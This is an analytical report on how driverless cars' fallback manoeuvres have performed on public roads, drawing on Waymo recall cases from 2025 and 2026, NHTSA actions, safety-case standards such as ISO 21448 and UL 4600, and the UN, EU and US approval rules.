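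In *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems*, Ackermann (2023) developed an emergency stopping system for research vehicles at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The thesis leaves evaluating the minimal risk condition in each situation to future work. For that, a maker would need to know how often traffic hits stopped vehicles on different kinds of road and how long its own crews take to arrive. Fleet operators can measure crew arrival times from their records.

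The first is harder to measure, but a rough figure is often enough. In the motorway example, a car with working sensors should leave the lane if it expects to wait more than about a second. If both collision rates were a hundred times lower than assumed, the limit would rise to only about two minutes, and few recovery crews arrive that fast. A car that cannot see where it is going needs much better estimates. If the true rates were half those assumed, its limit would rise from 21 minutes to 42, and a crew could easily arrive between those times.

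## How have fallbacks performed on public roads?

The public record of fallbacks consists mostly of failures, because recall filings, police complaints and bystanders' videos all result from something going wrong. In some cases the software never started a fallback and the car drove on. In others it detected the problem but selected the wrong manoeuvre. Sometimes each car's stop was defensible on its own, but the stopped cars together blocked a street or an emergency crew.

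Most of the detailed evidence is about Waymo, which leads the American robotaxi business and has had to explain its faults to federal regulators at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

### Into closed freeway lanes

Waymo's driverless cars began using freeways in November 2025. Between April and November 2026, they entered closed lanes at least 24 times, according to the company's recall filings and press accounts of them:

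| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned roadworks in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, issued a recall in June and began to return on 25 June |
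| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars entered closed lanes | Narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered roadworks marked off by cones | Added limits on 10 and 11 November, then left freeways nationwide |

In May, a car carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée drove through a construction zone, according to his account in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Slade remembered construction signs and police in the distance, and said the car sped up. Police chased it, and it eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

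Waymo's filing for the June recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 cars. It attributes the May entries into construction zones to software that failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. With the first fault, the car never started a fallback; with the second, it chose the wrong manoeuvre. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the seven cars had each fault.

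The June update addressed both causes and also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Slowing down is a sensible response to an uncertain alarm. Braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 106 metres to stop from 65 mph but 10 metres from 20 mph, so only the slower car could stop in time for a worker 50 metres ahead. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned roadworks and gave remote agents more ways to help a car already in a construction zone.

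Every driverless car had the new software by 29 June, and in September Waymo extended its freeway service to Austin. The published count of new entries into closed lanes starts on 1 October, so it does not show whether there were any over the summer. On 5 November, three of the cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. According to the November filing, as reported by Tiền Phong, a car may keep driving at high speed after it enters a closed lane. In those cases the slowdown added in June apparently did not start, probably because the software still had not detected the roadworks.

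Eighteen of the 24 entries happened on four days. Human drivers make their mistakes more or less separately, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one car misreads a layout of cones, the next may too. If Waymo had closed that stretch of road to the rest of its fleet after the first entry on each of those days, it might have prevented up to 14 others. This assumes that each day's entries happened at the same place and far enough apart in time for a warning to reach the later cars.

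California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, five days after one of the company's cars tried to pass the police traffic break on Interstate 280. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to both Waymo's commercial permit and its driverless testing permit. The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The department has given no timetable, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

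The order applies only in California, but Waymo also suspended freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, among other reports). The company announced another recall, of 4,488 cars, on 20 November. It was still working on a remedy on 30 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

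Until there is a remedy, Waymo is keeping its driverless cars off all freeways so that they don't encounter closed lanes there. A car can follow this limit reliably because it only has to check its position on a map. The narrower limits of 6 November aimed to reduce the cars' exposure to closures while still allowing them on freeways, but three cars drove into roadworks three days later.

### Slowing down for a flood

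On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed down and drove in anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

This car had the information it needed, unlike one that misses a construction zone. Slowing down is right for a large puddle, but a slow car can still lose control in deep water. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 40 mph stops in about 40 metres on a road with good grip, so this one could have stopped before the water if it detected the flood far enough ahead. The filing does not give the detection distance.

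The software also had to act without knowing the depth. Suppose that a needless stop on such a road causes a crash once in 10,000 times, and that driving into water that is too deep causes equally serious harm once in ten. If q is the chance that the water is too deep, the car should stop when:

q × 0.1 > 0.0001

The car should stop if there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the water is too deep. The figures behind this threshold are assumptions, but driving on into "potentially untraversable" water would be justified only if the harm from stopping were much closer to the harm from entering water that is too deep.

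Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high, rather than making them stop at floodwater. This in effect shrinks the ODD, and it depends on predicting where water will collect. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation, which found that a passenger escaped through a window after a Waymo drove into floodwater.

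### Setting off again beside a school bus

Waymo's December 2025 recall concerned cars that slowed or stopped correctly for school buses but then drove on too soon. The software has features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could calculate that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved out of the way while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

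According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), those features had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The behaviour began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. The new predictions made the software wrongly classify the car as blocking someone, so a rule meant to help buses led the car to drive past them.

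Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions connected with the fault. The citations were all between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over making way for another vehicle.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it was in place. One of these was the January incident in Austin, where a remote agent had wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were inactive. The car moved off because of that error, which correcting the software's priorities could not prevent.

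Several of the worst failures share this pattern. The Waymo that lost sight of a police officer had first stopped as ordered, and the Cruise car in San Francisco had stopped before it dragged the woman underneath it. Each car should have needed clear evidence that the reason for stopping was gone before it moved again. For a school bus, that evidence could be a retracted stop arm and signals that are off, not just a clear road or a guess that someone wants to pass. But needing more evidence will also keep cars stopped in the road for longer.

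### When the stopped cars are the problem

After the fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymos got stuck in San Francisco. Heavy traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures blocked them, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Some stood still for so long that their batteries ran flat. Waymo's roadside crew cleared some of the cars, and tow trucks removed others. One Waymo caught fire after driving over fireworks, but there were no reports of injuries.

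A car surrounded by pedestrians and traffic should stop, and human drivers were stuck in the same streets. But a human driver can usually talk to a police officer, creep through a gap the officer opens, or reverse out when asked, while a driverless car may have to wait for its company to intervene.

The flat batteries show a weakness in treating a stopped car as stable. A waiting robotaxi still has to power its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If these use 3 kilowatts and the battery has 15 kilowatt-hours left, the car can wait for five hours. After that, it needs a tow even if the road clears. In a long traffic jam, a car could save enough charge to leave by switching off what it does not need.

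Stopped cars can also create work for the police. Maxwell reports that San Francisco officials told CNN officers are often called to help with stalled robotaxis. Waymo has also asked for welfare checks on passengers who did not get out, some of whom turned out to be drunk and asleep. The company says it has cut the emergency calls it makes about passengers by more than half.

Officials in Austin said that Waymos had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. A stopped car that does little harm on an empty street may do a great deal if an ambulance needs to pass. The car therefore needs to keep monitoring its surroundings while it waits, and to move aside if a siren approaches and the space around it is clear. It must still stay where it is if someone may be underneath.

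### NHTSA rejects the label

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about what he called a clear pattern of interference with emergency crews. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Its central sentence is 'Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases."'

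The letter calls the inability to detect and respond to such scenes a functional insufficiency, so a developer cannot answer the complaint by showing that every sensor worked and the software ran as written.

Whether NHTSA is right about the label depends on whether we consider one driver's experience or a whole fleet's. Suppose an average driver comes upon an emergency scene once every 5,000 miles, or about twice a year. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would then come upon 800 a week. Fires differ in appearance, but a company with that much experience can hardly call them unexpected.

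NHTSA said it would meet with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, and would continue to use its enforcement powers where they left significant safety problems unsolved. The letter set no deadline for a fix and no measure of success. Four months later, a Waymo tried to pass a line of patrol cars, and the company recalled its fleet because the cars did not reliably obey hand signals.

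New rules may have a more lasting effect. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release accompanying the letter, reports that the agency has begun to develop national competency standards for automated driving and its first major guidance for developers since 2017. Under American law, such standards must be objective. An objective test of an emergency scene needs a fixed arrangement of vehicles, lights and cones, so a developer could prepare its cars for exactly that arrangement. Testers could reduce this problem by drawing each layout at random from a large set.

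### Which of these events could nobody have foreseen?

Very few of the situations were surprising. Phoenix's roadworks were planned, with closure signs on the ramps. The date of the Fourth of July was known in advance. American learner drivers have to know to stop for a school bus. An industry consortium included flooded roads in its 2019 list of reasons to stop in the path, seven years before the car in San Antonio drove into the water. Police start traffic breaks without notice, but they use them routinely.

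Waymo attributes the incidents of its cars entering closed lanes to unusual circumstances, and Potter quotes the company calling them "largely isolated incidents". This explanation has some merit. An engineer can foresee roadworks without foreseeing every arrangement of cones, lorries and faded lines, and most of Waymo's trips pass without incident.

The argument is weaker as a defence of the fallback, though, because a fallback is supposed to work when the details are unfamiliar. A car can slow down for an arrangement of cones it has never encountered. The argument is weakest for the flood, because the software had already identified the danger.

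The problem that was hard to foresee was in the software. Waymo's engineers had no obvious reason to expect that better predictions of other drivers' intentions would make cars drive past stopped school buses. They could have found the fault by replaying old school-bus encounters with the new release, but only if each test ran until the bus pulled away, because a test that ended when the car stopped would have counted as a success.

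Making cars more willing to move could cause similar trouble elsewhere. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) mentions earlier reports that Waymo had made its software more assertive, around the time that one of its cars drove through a police standoff. The timing does not show that the change caused the incident. But the usual fix for cars that block streets is to make them hesitate less, and engineers need to check that this has not also made the cars less likely to stop when they should.

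### What the crash figures show

Waymo has done much better at avoiding injuries than at handling roadworks. The company claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries.

Chance alone could move the figures somewhat. If we treat the human numbers as exact and the crashes as independent, Waymo's three or so serious crashes are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from 85% to 99%. The range for injuries is narrower, roughly 80% to 85%, because that figure is based on about 180 vehicles in 271 million miles.

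How the human rate is calculated affects the comparison more than chance does. Waymo's benchmark represents the average driver, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the cars' advantage over a sober, attentive driver would probably be smaller. The average is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries a city avoids when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but it does not show that the cars handle any particular situation as well as a competent person would.

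A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 because the company put more cars on the road. If the rate fell in Los Angeles too, the distance driven there must have more than tripled. The analysis supports Waymo's claim that its cars are improving, but a falling rate does not confirm the size of their advantage over human drivers.

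The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo had the most trouble in 2026, because its human benchmark excludes them. A reader could accept every figure and still agree with California's order.

Crash counts miss most bad fallbacks. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane entries of October and November, so neither those entries nor the 12 school-bus citations added to its crash rate. When a dozen cars block a street for hours, crash data don't include the blockage unless there is a collision, and they never include a patient's longer wait for an ambulance.

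The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that an error is harmless. Applied to the 11 entries, the formula for failure-free driving gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in four would end in a collision. The real risk is surely much lower, but 11 entries are too few to prove it.

The avoided injuries deserve a great deal of weight. At Waymo's reported rates, about 840 fewer of its vehicles were in injury crashes over 271 million miles than would be expected with human drivers. The public record of blocked streets and closed lanes shows far less measured harm, but the delays caused by stopped cars haven't been measured. Companies can improve their fallbacks without losing the safety benefit in ordinary traffic, and they should still make cars that stop for floods.

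Bryant Walker Smith told CNN that robotaxis replace one set of transport problems with another. Passengers and other road users benefit from fewer crashes, while police officers, firefighters and road workers deal with many of the failed fallbacks.

### What companies do not publish

Other companies provide little basis for comparison. The Los Angeles Times notes that Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also claim their technology is safer than human drivers. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, but that is too early to show much about how the fleet performs. Chinese companies such as Baidu and Pony.ai also run driverless taxis, but American reporting rules do not cover their trips in China, so few known failures there could reflect either good fallbacks or incomplete reporting.

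Even for Waymo, outsiders mostly learn about a fallback when it fails in public. NHTSA told the company in its opening letter that it began its first school-bus investigation after a media report about a single car. Waymo's own monitoring had recorded an event on 22 September 2025 in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. The event led to no citation, and Waymo later identified it as the first known case of the fault. Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near misses to regulators, but the bill failed to advance.

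Without a count of successes, nobody outside Waymo can calculate how often a fallback fails. The company provides more than half a million rides a week, so the 11 autumn entries into closed lanes amount to roughly one in 260,000 rides. That figure understates the failure rate, because most rides never come near a closed freeway lane. The cars failed at one in 100 closures if they met 1,100 in that period, or one in 10,000 if they met 110,000. The first rate would be alarming, while the second might be better than human drivers manage, though there is no good figure for how often people drive into closed lanes either.

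Crash data leave out stops that end without a crash, so they also don't show how often cautious cars block the road unnecessarily. Suppose one company's cars stop for every flooded street and for 500 harmless puddles a day, while another company's cars never stop for puddles but enter a flood once a year. Crash data might show no difference between them. To compare the two, a regulator would need to know how many floods and puddles each fleet encountered, how its cars responded, and how long they blocked the road.

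Waymo came closest to publishing a failure rate after the December 2025 power cut, when it reported how many dark traffic signals its cars crossed and how often they stalled. The two counts measure different things, so dividing one by the other does not give a failure rate. Together, though, they show that the cars usually got through but stalled often enough to matter.

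## How can a maker justify a fallback for situations nobody foresaw?

A company that puts driverless cars on the road has to convince a regulator, an insurer or its own board that the fallback will work in situations its engineers have never met. Its evidence comes from recorded drives, simulations and track tests, which cover only situations they have already met. The maker of the taxi at the trench may be able to show that its cars pulled over correctly at 400 other blocked streets, but it still needs a reason to think that those results predict what its cars will do at the next one.

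Nobody can support the claim that a car will handle every scene, but a maker can make a narrower claim, such as that the car pulls over and stops when it finds no path within its safety limits. This is easier to support because engineers can test it without listing every reason why a path might be missing. However, whether the car will detect that it has no safe path, and whether stopping is the right response, still depend on the scene.

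### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the main international standard on this problem. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers functional insufficiencies, such as a missing rule about staying behind weaving patrol cars, or camera software that cannot pick out dark cones at night. An insufficiency can stay hidden for years until a triggering condition, such as low sun or an odd layout of cones, exposes it. A related standard, ISO 26262, covers faults.

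The standard sorts situations by whether the maker knows about them and whether the car behaves safely in them:

| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **The maker knows the situation** | A red light at an ordinary junction | A flooded road, once a car has driven into one |
| **The maker does not know it** | A carnival float that the car happens to pass correctly | A situation that will first come to light through a near miss or a crash |

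For each known unsafe situation, engineers can redesign the software, exclude the situation from the ODD or make the car fall back, and then test the change. To find unknown unsafe situations, they analyse how each component could go wrong, vary scenes in simulation and drive long distances without a script. Once they find one, they can deal with it in the same way.

ISO 21448 requires a maker to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, not to prove that no unknown unsafe situations remain. The maker chooses an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of injuries, and derives a validation target from it, such as a distance that the cars must drive without hazardous behaviour. It then argues that the cars have met the target and that several different kinds of search for unsafe situations have almost stopped finding new ones.

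The number of unknown situations matters less than how often cars meet them and how badly the encounters end. Engineers usually draw the four groups as areas and speak of shrinking the unknown unsafe one, which can obscure this point. When the list of situations is heavy-tailed, a maker may have found only a small share of the possible surprises and still face little risk, if the car copes with most of the others.

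If a car's fallback stops it safely in front of something nobody foresaw, the situation was never unsafe for that car. Improving the fallback can therefore remove many unknown dangers at once, whereas searching for dangers removes them one by one.

Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, in *Complementary Discussion for Challenge Classification*, see limits to both scenario tests and minimal risk conditions. They note that a car may avoid the opening position of a test scenario, which makes the result irrelevant. For example, a car that always leaves a long gap may never get into the tight cut-in that the testers prepared. The researchers expect minimal risk conditions to help when the surroundings change in foreseeable ways, but warn that the car may detect some changes too late to avoid an accident.

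### The argument for a fallback

A safety case brings the evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers safety cases for autonomous products. Philip Koopman led its drafting. The maker must write the argument, consider long lists of hazards and possible oversights, and justify leaving any of them out, but the standard sets no pass mark for driving. Someone independent of the development work then assesses the case. UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that can reveal after launch that a claim in the safety case was wrong.

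ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, gives guidance on designing and validating Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. It connects work that companies often split between departments, such as functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity, so that the results support one argument. Neither document specifies how good a fallback has to be.

For the taxi, the main claim might be: "In city-centre situations that the design did not provide for, the fallback keeps the risk acceptably low." Five sub-claims could support it:

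| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | An event that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The fallback starts when the car needs it | Results on surprises that the developers had not seen | A car drives on into a closed lane |
| Once started, it ends in a stop | Tests with a disabled brake unit, computer or power supply | A car loses power before it reaches the kerb |
| The stop is tolerable | Records of where each car stopped, for how long and what happened around it | A car stops between a crossing gate and the tracks |
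| Needless stops are rare | A review of stops by people who did not build the system | Cars stop for puddles all over the city |
| Surprises on the road lead to improvements | Tests of each fix, and a count of repeat events | Cars keep passing school buses after a recall |

The maker also has to state what the argument assumes, including the software version, the streets and the weather, and show that the five sub-claims are enough to support the main claim. The first sub-claim, for example, doesn't cover whether the fallback starts early, so an argument that counts every alarm as a success could include cars that began braking when they were already in the water.

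A fallback must both detect the problem in time and bring the car to a tolerable stop. Suppose a taxi needs its fallback for an unforeseen scene once every 100,000 miles. The fallback starts in time in 90% of these scenes, and 95% of the resulting stops are tolerable. Then 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, end well, and the car handles one such scene badly about every 690,000 miles. Perfecting only the stops would reduce that to one every million miles, while perfecting only detection would reduce it to one every 2 million. In this example, the maker's money is better spent on detection, although tests of stopping are much easier to carry out and would probably fill more of the safety case.

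The first and fourth sub-claims are also hard to satisfy together, because a more sensitive monitor usually causes more needless stops. A maker should therefore support both with results from the same version at the same settings. Otherwise it could report the detection rate with a sensitive monitor and the stopping rate with a less sensitive one.

### What failure-free miles can support

Suppose that a fleet has driven 30 million miles and the maker's reviewers have found no failed fallback, meaning no case in which a car needed one and either drove on or stopped somewhere intolerable. The true failure rate may still be above zero. For rare, independent failures, RAND's formula for failure-free driving simplifies to an upper limit r on the failures per mile after n clean miles:

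r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If test cars have driven 30 million miles without a fallback failure, the maker can use the statistical rule of three to set an upper limit on the failure rate. The limit is 3 / 30,000,000, so the maker can say with 95% confidence that fallbacks fail no more than once every 10 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would still have about 21 failures a year. A single failure in the record would raise the limit to about one in 6.3 million miles.

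The calculation treats all 30 million miles as tests of one system. If the maker releases new software every four weeks, each version drives 16 million miles before the next replaces it. Its own record can therefore never support a limit better than one failure in 5.3 million miles, however long the fleet has been running.

It is often reasonable for the maker to claim that evidence about emergency stops from earlier miles still holds after an update to, say, parking behaviour, but the maker needs to justify that claim separately. After Waymo changed how its cars predict other road users' actions, a long-standing rule about making way began to send the cars past stopped school buses. Gyllenhammar and colleagues doubt that field tests are a feasible way to validate software when a company releases it so often. They also expect changes to the ODD or the system's architecture to require a new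 analysis of the system's minimal risk conditions, which would take time because engineers probably cannot automate all of it.

The limit is also weaker in a new city. If the fleet drove only 600,000 of its 30 million miles there, the local record supports a limit of one failure in 200,000 miles, which is fifty times weaker than the limit from the full record. Much of what the cars learned about pedestrians and junctions will still apply. But if the new city has snow and the old ones did not, the older miles provide no evidence about how the cars handle snow.

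The clean record also depends on reviewers finding the failures. A car that misreads a scene with full confidence sends no alarm, and if nobody is hurt, reviewers may never learn of the failure. If they find only half of all failures, the limit doubles to one in 5 million miles.

Surprises that happen after the software is finished provide better evidence about the unforeseen, because no engineer could have prepared the software for those particular events. The maker could freeze a version, collect the next 200 surprises from the road, including ones that riders or police reported, and replay them to see whether the software would have started its fallback in time. If it missed none, the rule of three would put its miss rate below 1.5%. If it missed six, the best estimate would be 3%, and the true rate could be as high as about 6%. A replay cannot show how other drivers would have reacted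 to the stop, so this test supports the first sub-claim better than the third.

Makers can also measure events that happen more often than failures. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, summarises European Commission research on a large American collection of drives with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The researchers tested how well simple measurements separated crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time-to-collision scored 0.832. A maker could therefore treat a rise in short gaps as a warning before crashes happen, but it would be a poor warning of failures that don't involve short gaps, such as a car stopping on railway tracks.

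### What the UN adopted in June 2026

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two closely related sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a separate treaty that also includes the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

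Regulation 185 was still a draft on 30 July, when a notice from the United Nations (2026) opened a six-month objection period. It becomes law at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object. A country that objects, or that announces in time that it will not apply the regulation from that date, does not have to follow it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

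Under the global regulation, by contrast, each country in that treaty is expected to start bringing all or part of the text into its own law, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). A country that concludes it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

Both texts centre on the maker's argument. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict tests with pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs reproduces this part of the session report alongside *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a document from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. Regulation 157 takes the older approach by setting a ten-second wait for the driver, but nobody could set a comparable number for every event that might stop a robotaxi.

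The central duty has two parts. As Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes it, the ADS must be free from unreasonable risk and must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers in the American market, quotes further duties from the draft of early 2026:

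- The car's driving behaviour must not cause collisions.
- The car must comply with the traffic rules of the place where it drives.
- After a collision, it must remain stationary "unless directed by a road safety agent".
- The maker must document a safety case that covers reasonably foreseeable situations, and have it independently reviewed.
- The maker must report certain events after launch, and file periodic reports.

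The duty to remain stationary would have applied to the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, because its software recognised that there had been a collision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that help may take a long time to arrive in many parts of the United States. That is a real drawback on a motorway but a smaller one in a city street.

Under the rules, a fallback ends in a "mitigated risk condition". UNECE's *ADS*, a proposal for late changes to the global text, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one of its tables with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is more accurate, since a car that stops in a traffic lane has rarely reached the lowest possible risk. Like SAE's 2021 definition, it does not specify how safe the stop must be.

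The steps the car must take to get there depend on whether the design includes a fallback user. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains the two categories. An ADSF-1 feature may ask a person to take over, but it must check that the person is ready and bring the car to a mitigated risk condition if nobody responds. An ADSF-2 feature works without such a person, so whenever a fallback is needed, it must bring the car to that condition itself.

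Regulation 185 also prohibits unreasonable disruption of traffic. Every car disrupts traffic a little, so officials have had to work out what is reasonable. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), which proposes an explanation of this rule, would allow normal interactions such as joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn, even though other drivers have to adjust. A car that blocks a street for ten minutes because it has met something strange is much harder to judge, and it may also be complying with the duty to avoid collisions.

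The comparison with a careful driver also leaves the maker much freedom. Under proposed wording in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, makers explain how they apply the comparison, and no method counts as better than another in advance. One maker might compare its cars with crash data from selected human drivers. Another might describe how a careful driver behaves in a given scene and test whether its car does the same.

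Crash data are the stronger basis for justifying a fallback in common events, because a maker cannot tailor them as easily as a description of careful behaviour. But they are nearly useless for unforeseen scenes, since nobody records how often people mishandle traffic breaks or floods, so a description of careful behaviour works better there. Few people would dispute that a careful driver stops before water of unknown depth, and by that standard the Waymo in San Antonio failed, whatever its crash rate.

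### Two disputes over the stop

Officials and industry have been writing guidance on how to apply the rules, and two April 2026 proposals from SAE deal directly with the fallback.

SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) says that after leaving the ODD, a car must aim to stop in a safe location and comply with traffic rules, whether or not it is designed with a fallback user. This rejects an implication in an earlier version of the guidance that a car designed without a fallback user could meet a lower standard for its stop because the other kind of car has a person present.

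SAE's position makes more sense. If a Level 3 car stops in a bad place, the person in the driver's seat can often move it within a minute. An empty robotaxi in the same place has to wait for a recovery crew, so where it stops matters more. The duty is to "aim" for a safe location, which already allows for a broken axle or a road without a shoulder. It therefore doesn't need to be more lenient for cars with nobody to hand over to, even though they will have to stop more often, sometimes where no good spot exists.

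SAE's second proposal is harder to support. The rules require makers to report when an ADS needs to reach a mitigated risk condition but fails to. SAE's *ADS* (2026) argues that this requirement does not cover a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, because the regulation does not define an unsafe place. It also argues that the requirement does not cover conflicts with other road users while the car is on its way to the stop.

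SAE's reading of the text may be correct. A company cannot sensibly report against an undefined term, and guidance should not create new legal duties. But if a car stopped on a level crossing during a fallback and a train stopped just in time, this item would not require a report, because the car did reach a stopped state. Another item might cover the event if somebody were hurt. Under SAE's reading, the maker would not have to tell the regulator about many of the events that could disprove the claim in its safety case that stops are tolerable.

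Regulators could fix the gap without a perfect definition by requiring a report for any stop on railway tracks, in front of a fire station or in a motorway lane, and for any stop outside a parking space that lasts more than, say, ten minutes. These criteria would miss some bad stops and catch some harmless ones, but a company would need only the stop's location and duration to apply them.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper of September 2026 lists open questions about how to define a mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risk, and what a car must do after reaching one. Another British paper suggests possible new requirements for cars when expected remote support does not arrive, as happened at San Francisco's dark junctions in December 2025.

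### Approval in Europe, self-certification in America

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding EU rules for driverless vehicles in predefined areas, driverless vehicles on fixed routes between two hubs, and automated valet parking. It is one of the few legal texts that mention edge cases by name. It includes them among the "critical scenarios" that lead to emergency operation, and describes them as unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability.

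To get approval, a maker must explain its fallback strategy, when the car asks a remote operator for help, and how it chose its test scenarios. It must also declare that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The authority or its technical service then assesses the system against the regulation's specifications.

Under the EU definition, a risk is unreasonable if the overall level is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A maker whose cars cause far fewer injuries might argue that its overall risk is acceptable despite some poor fallbacks. An authority that emphasizes the word "situations" could answer that the cars must also match human drivers at roadworks. The UN's benchmark, a careful driver, appears stricter than the EU's because many human drivers are not careful.

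The EU rules also cover a car that has stopped somewhere awkward. An operator, on board or remote, may ask the stopped car to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, using whatever capabilities it still has. The ADS does the driving, and a remote operator may make the request only if it is safe. At 6 km/h, a car travels 100 metres in about a minute, which would be far enough to clear many junctions.

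*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type, but only for automated valet parking. The ODD for valet parking is small enough for regulators to rely on traditional tests. The car may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must not hit anything in its path. Testers take the smallest object the system has to detect and place it behind a bend, near the top of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The authority sets the pass marks. The car must go straight to a minimal risk condition when it recognises damage or misuse, but it need not do so when a brief positioning error only makes it appear to have left the ODD.

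Unexpected things can happen in a car park, but a vehicle moving at walking pace can usually stop before they cause harm. Regulators have no list of tests for city streets that they could trust in the same way.

| | UN Regulation 185 | EU 2022/1426 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before sale | An authority assesses the safety case | An authority assesses the maker's documents and test results | None at federal level; the maker certifies its own vehicles |
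| Benchmark for driving | A competent and careful human driver | A manually driven vehicle in comparable service | No federal standard yet |
| Status | Open to objections until about 30 January 2027 | In force, with a cap on numbers outside valet parking | Recalls, incident reports and voluntary guidance |

American regulators mostly act after a car is on the road. NHTSA can investigate a defect and press for a recall, as it did over school buses and closed lanes, and its July letter on emergency scenes relied on the same powers. It also collects incident reports, and in a 2026 notice it asked to renew that reporting system for three years with fewer demands on companies.

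NHTSA is also revising its guidance, which will remain voluntary for companies. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the proposed chapters include safety cases, work zones, emergency responders, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, and that the public can comment until 31 July 2027. These topics closely match the failures of 2023 to 2026.

An approval authority can refuse a weak argument before anyone is exposed to the car, but it has to judge it with little evidence from real use. American regulators get plenty of that evidence, but people who share the road with the cars are exposed to the risk while it accumulates. China is taking a third course. Its representative described national rules based on the UN draft but with additional and more detailed provisions, according to a session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces alongside UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

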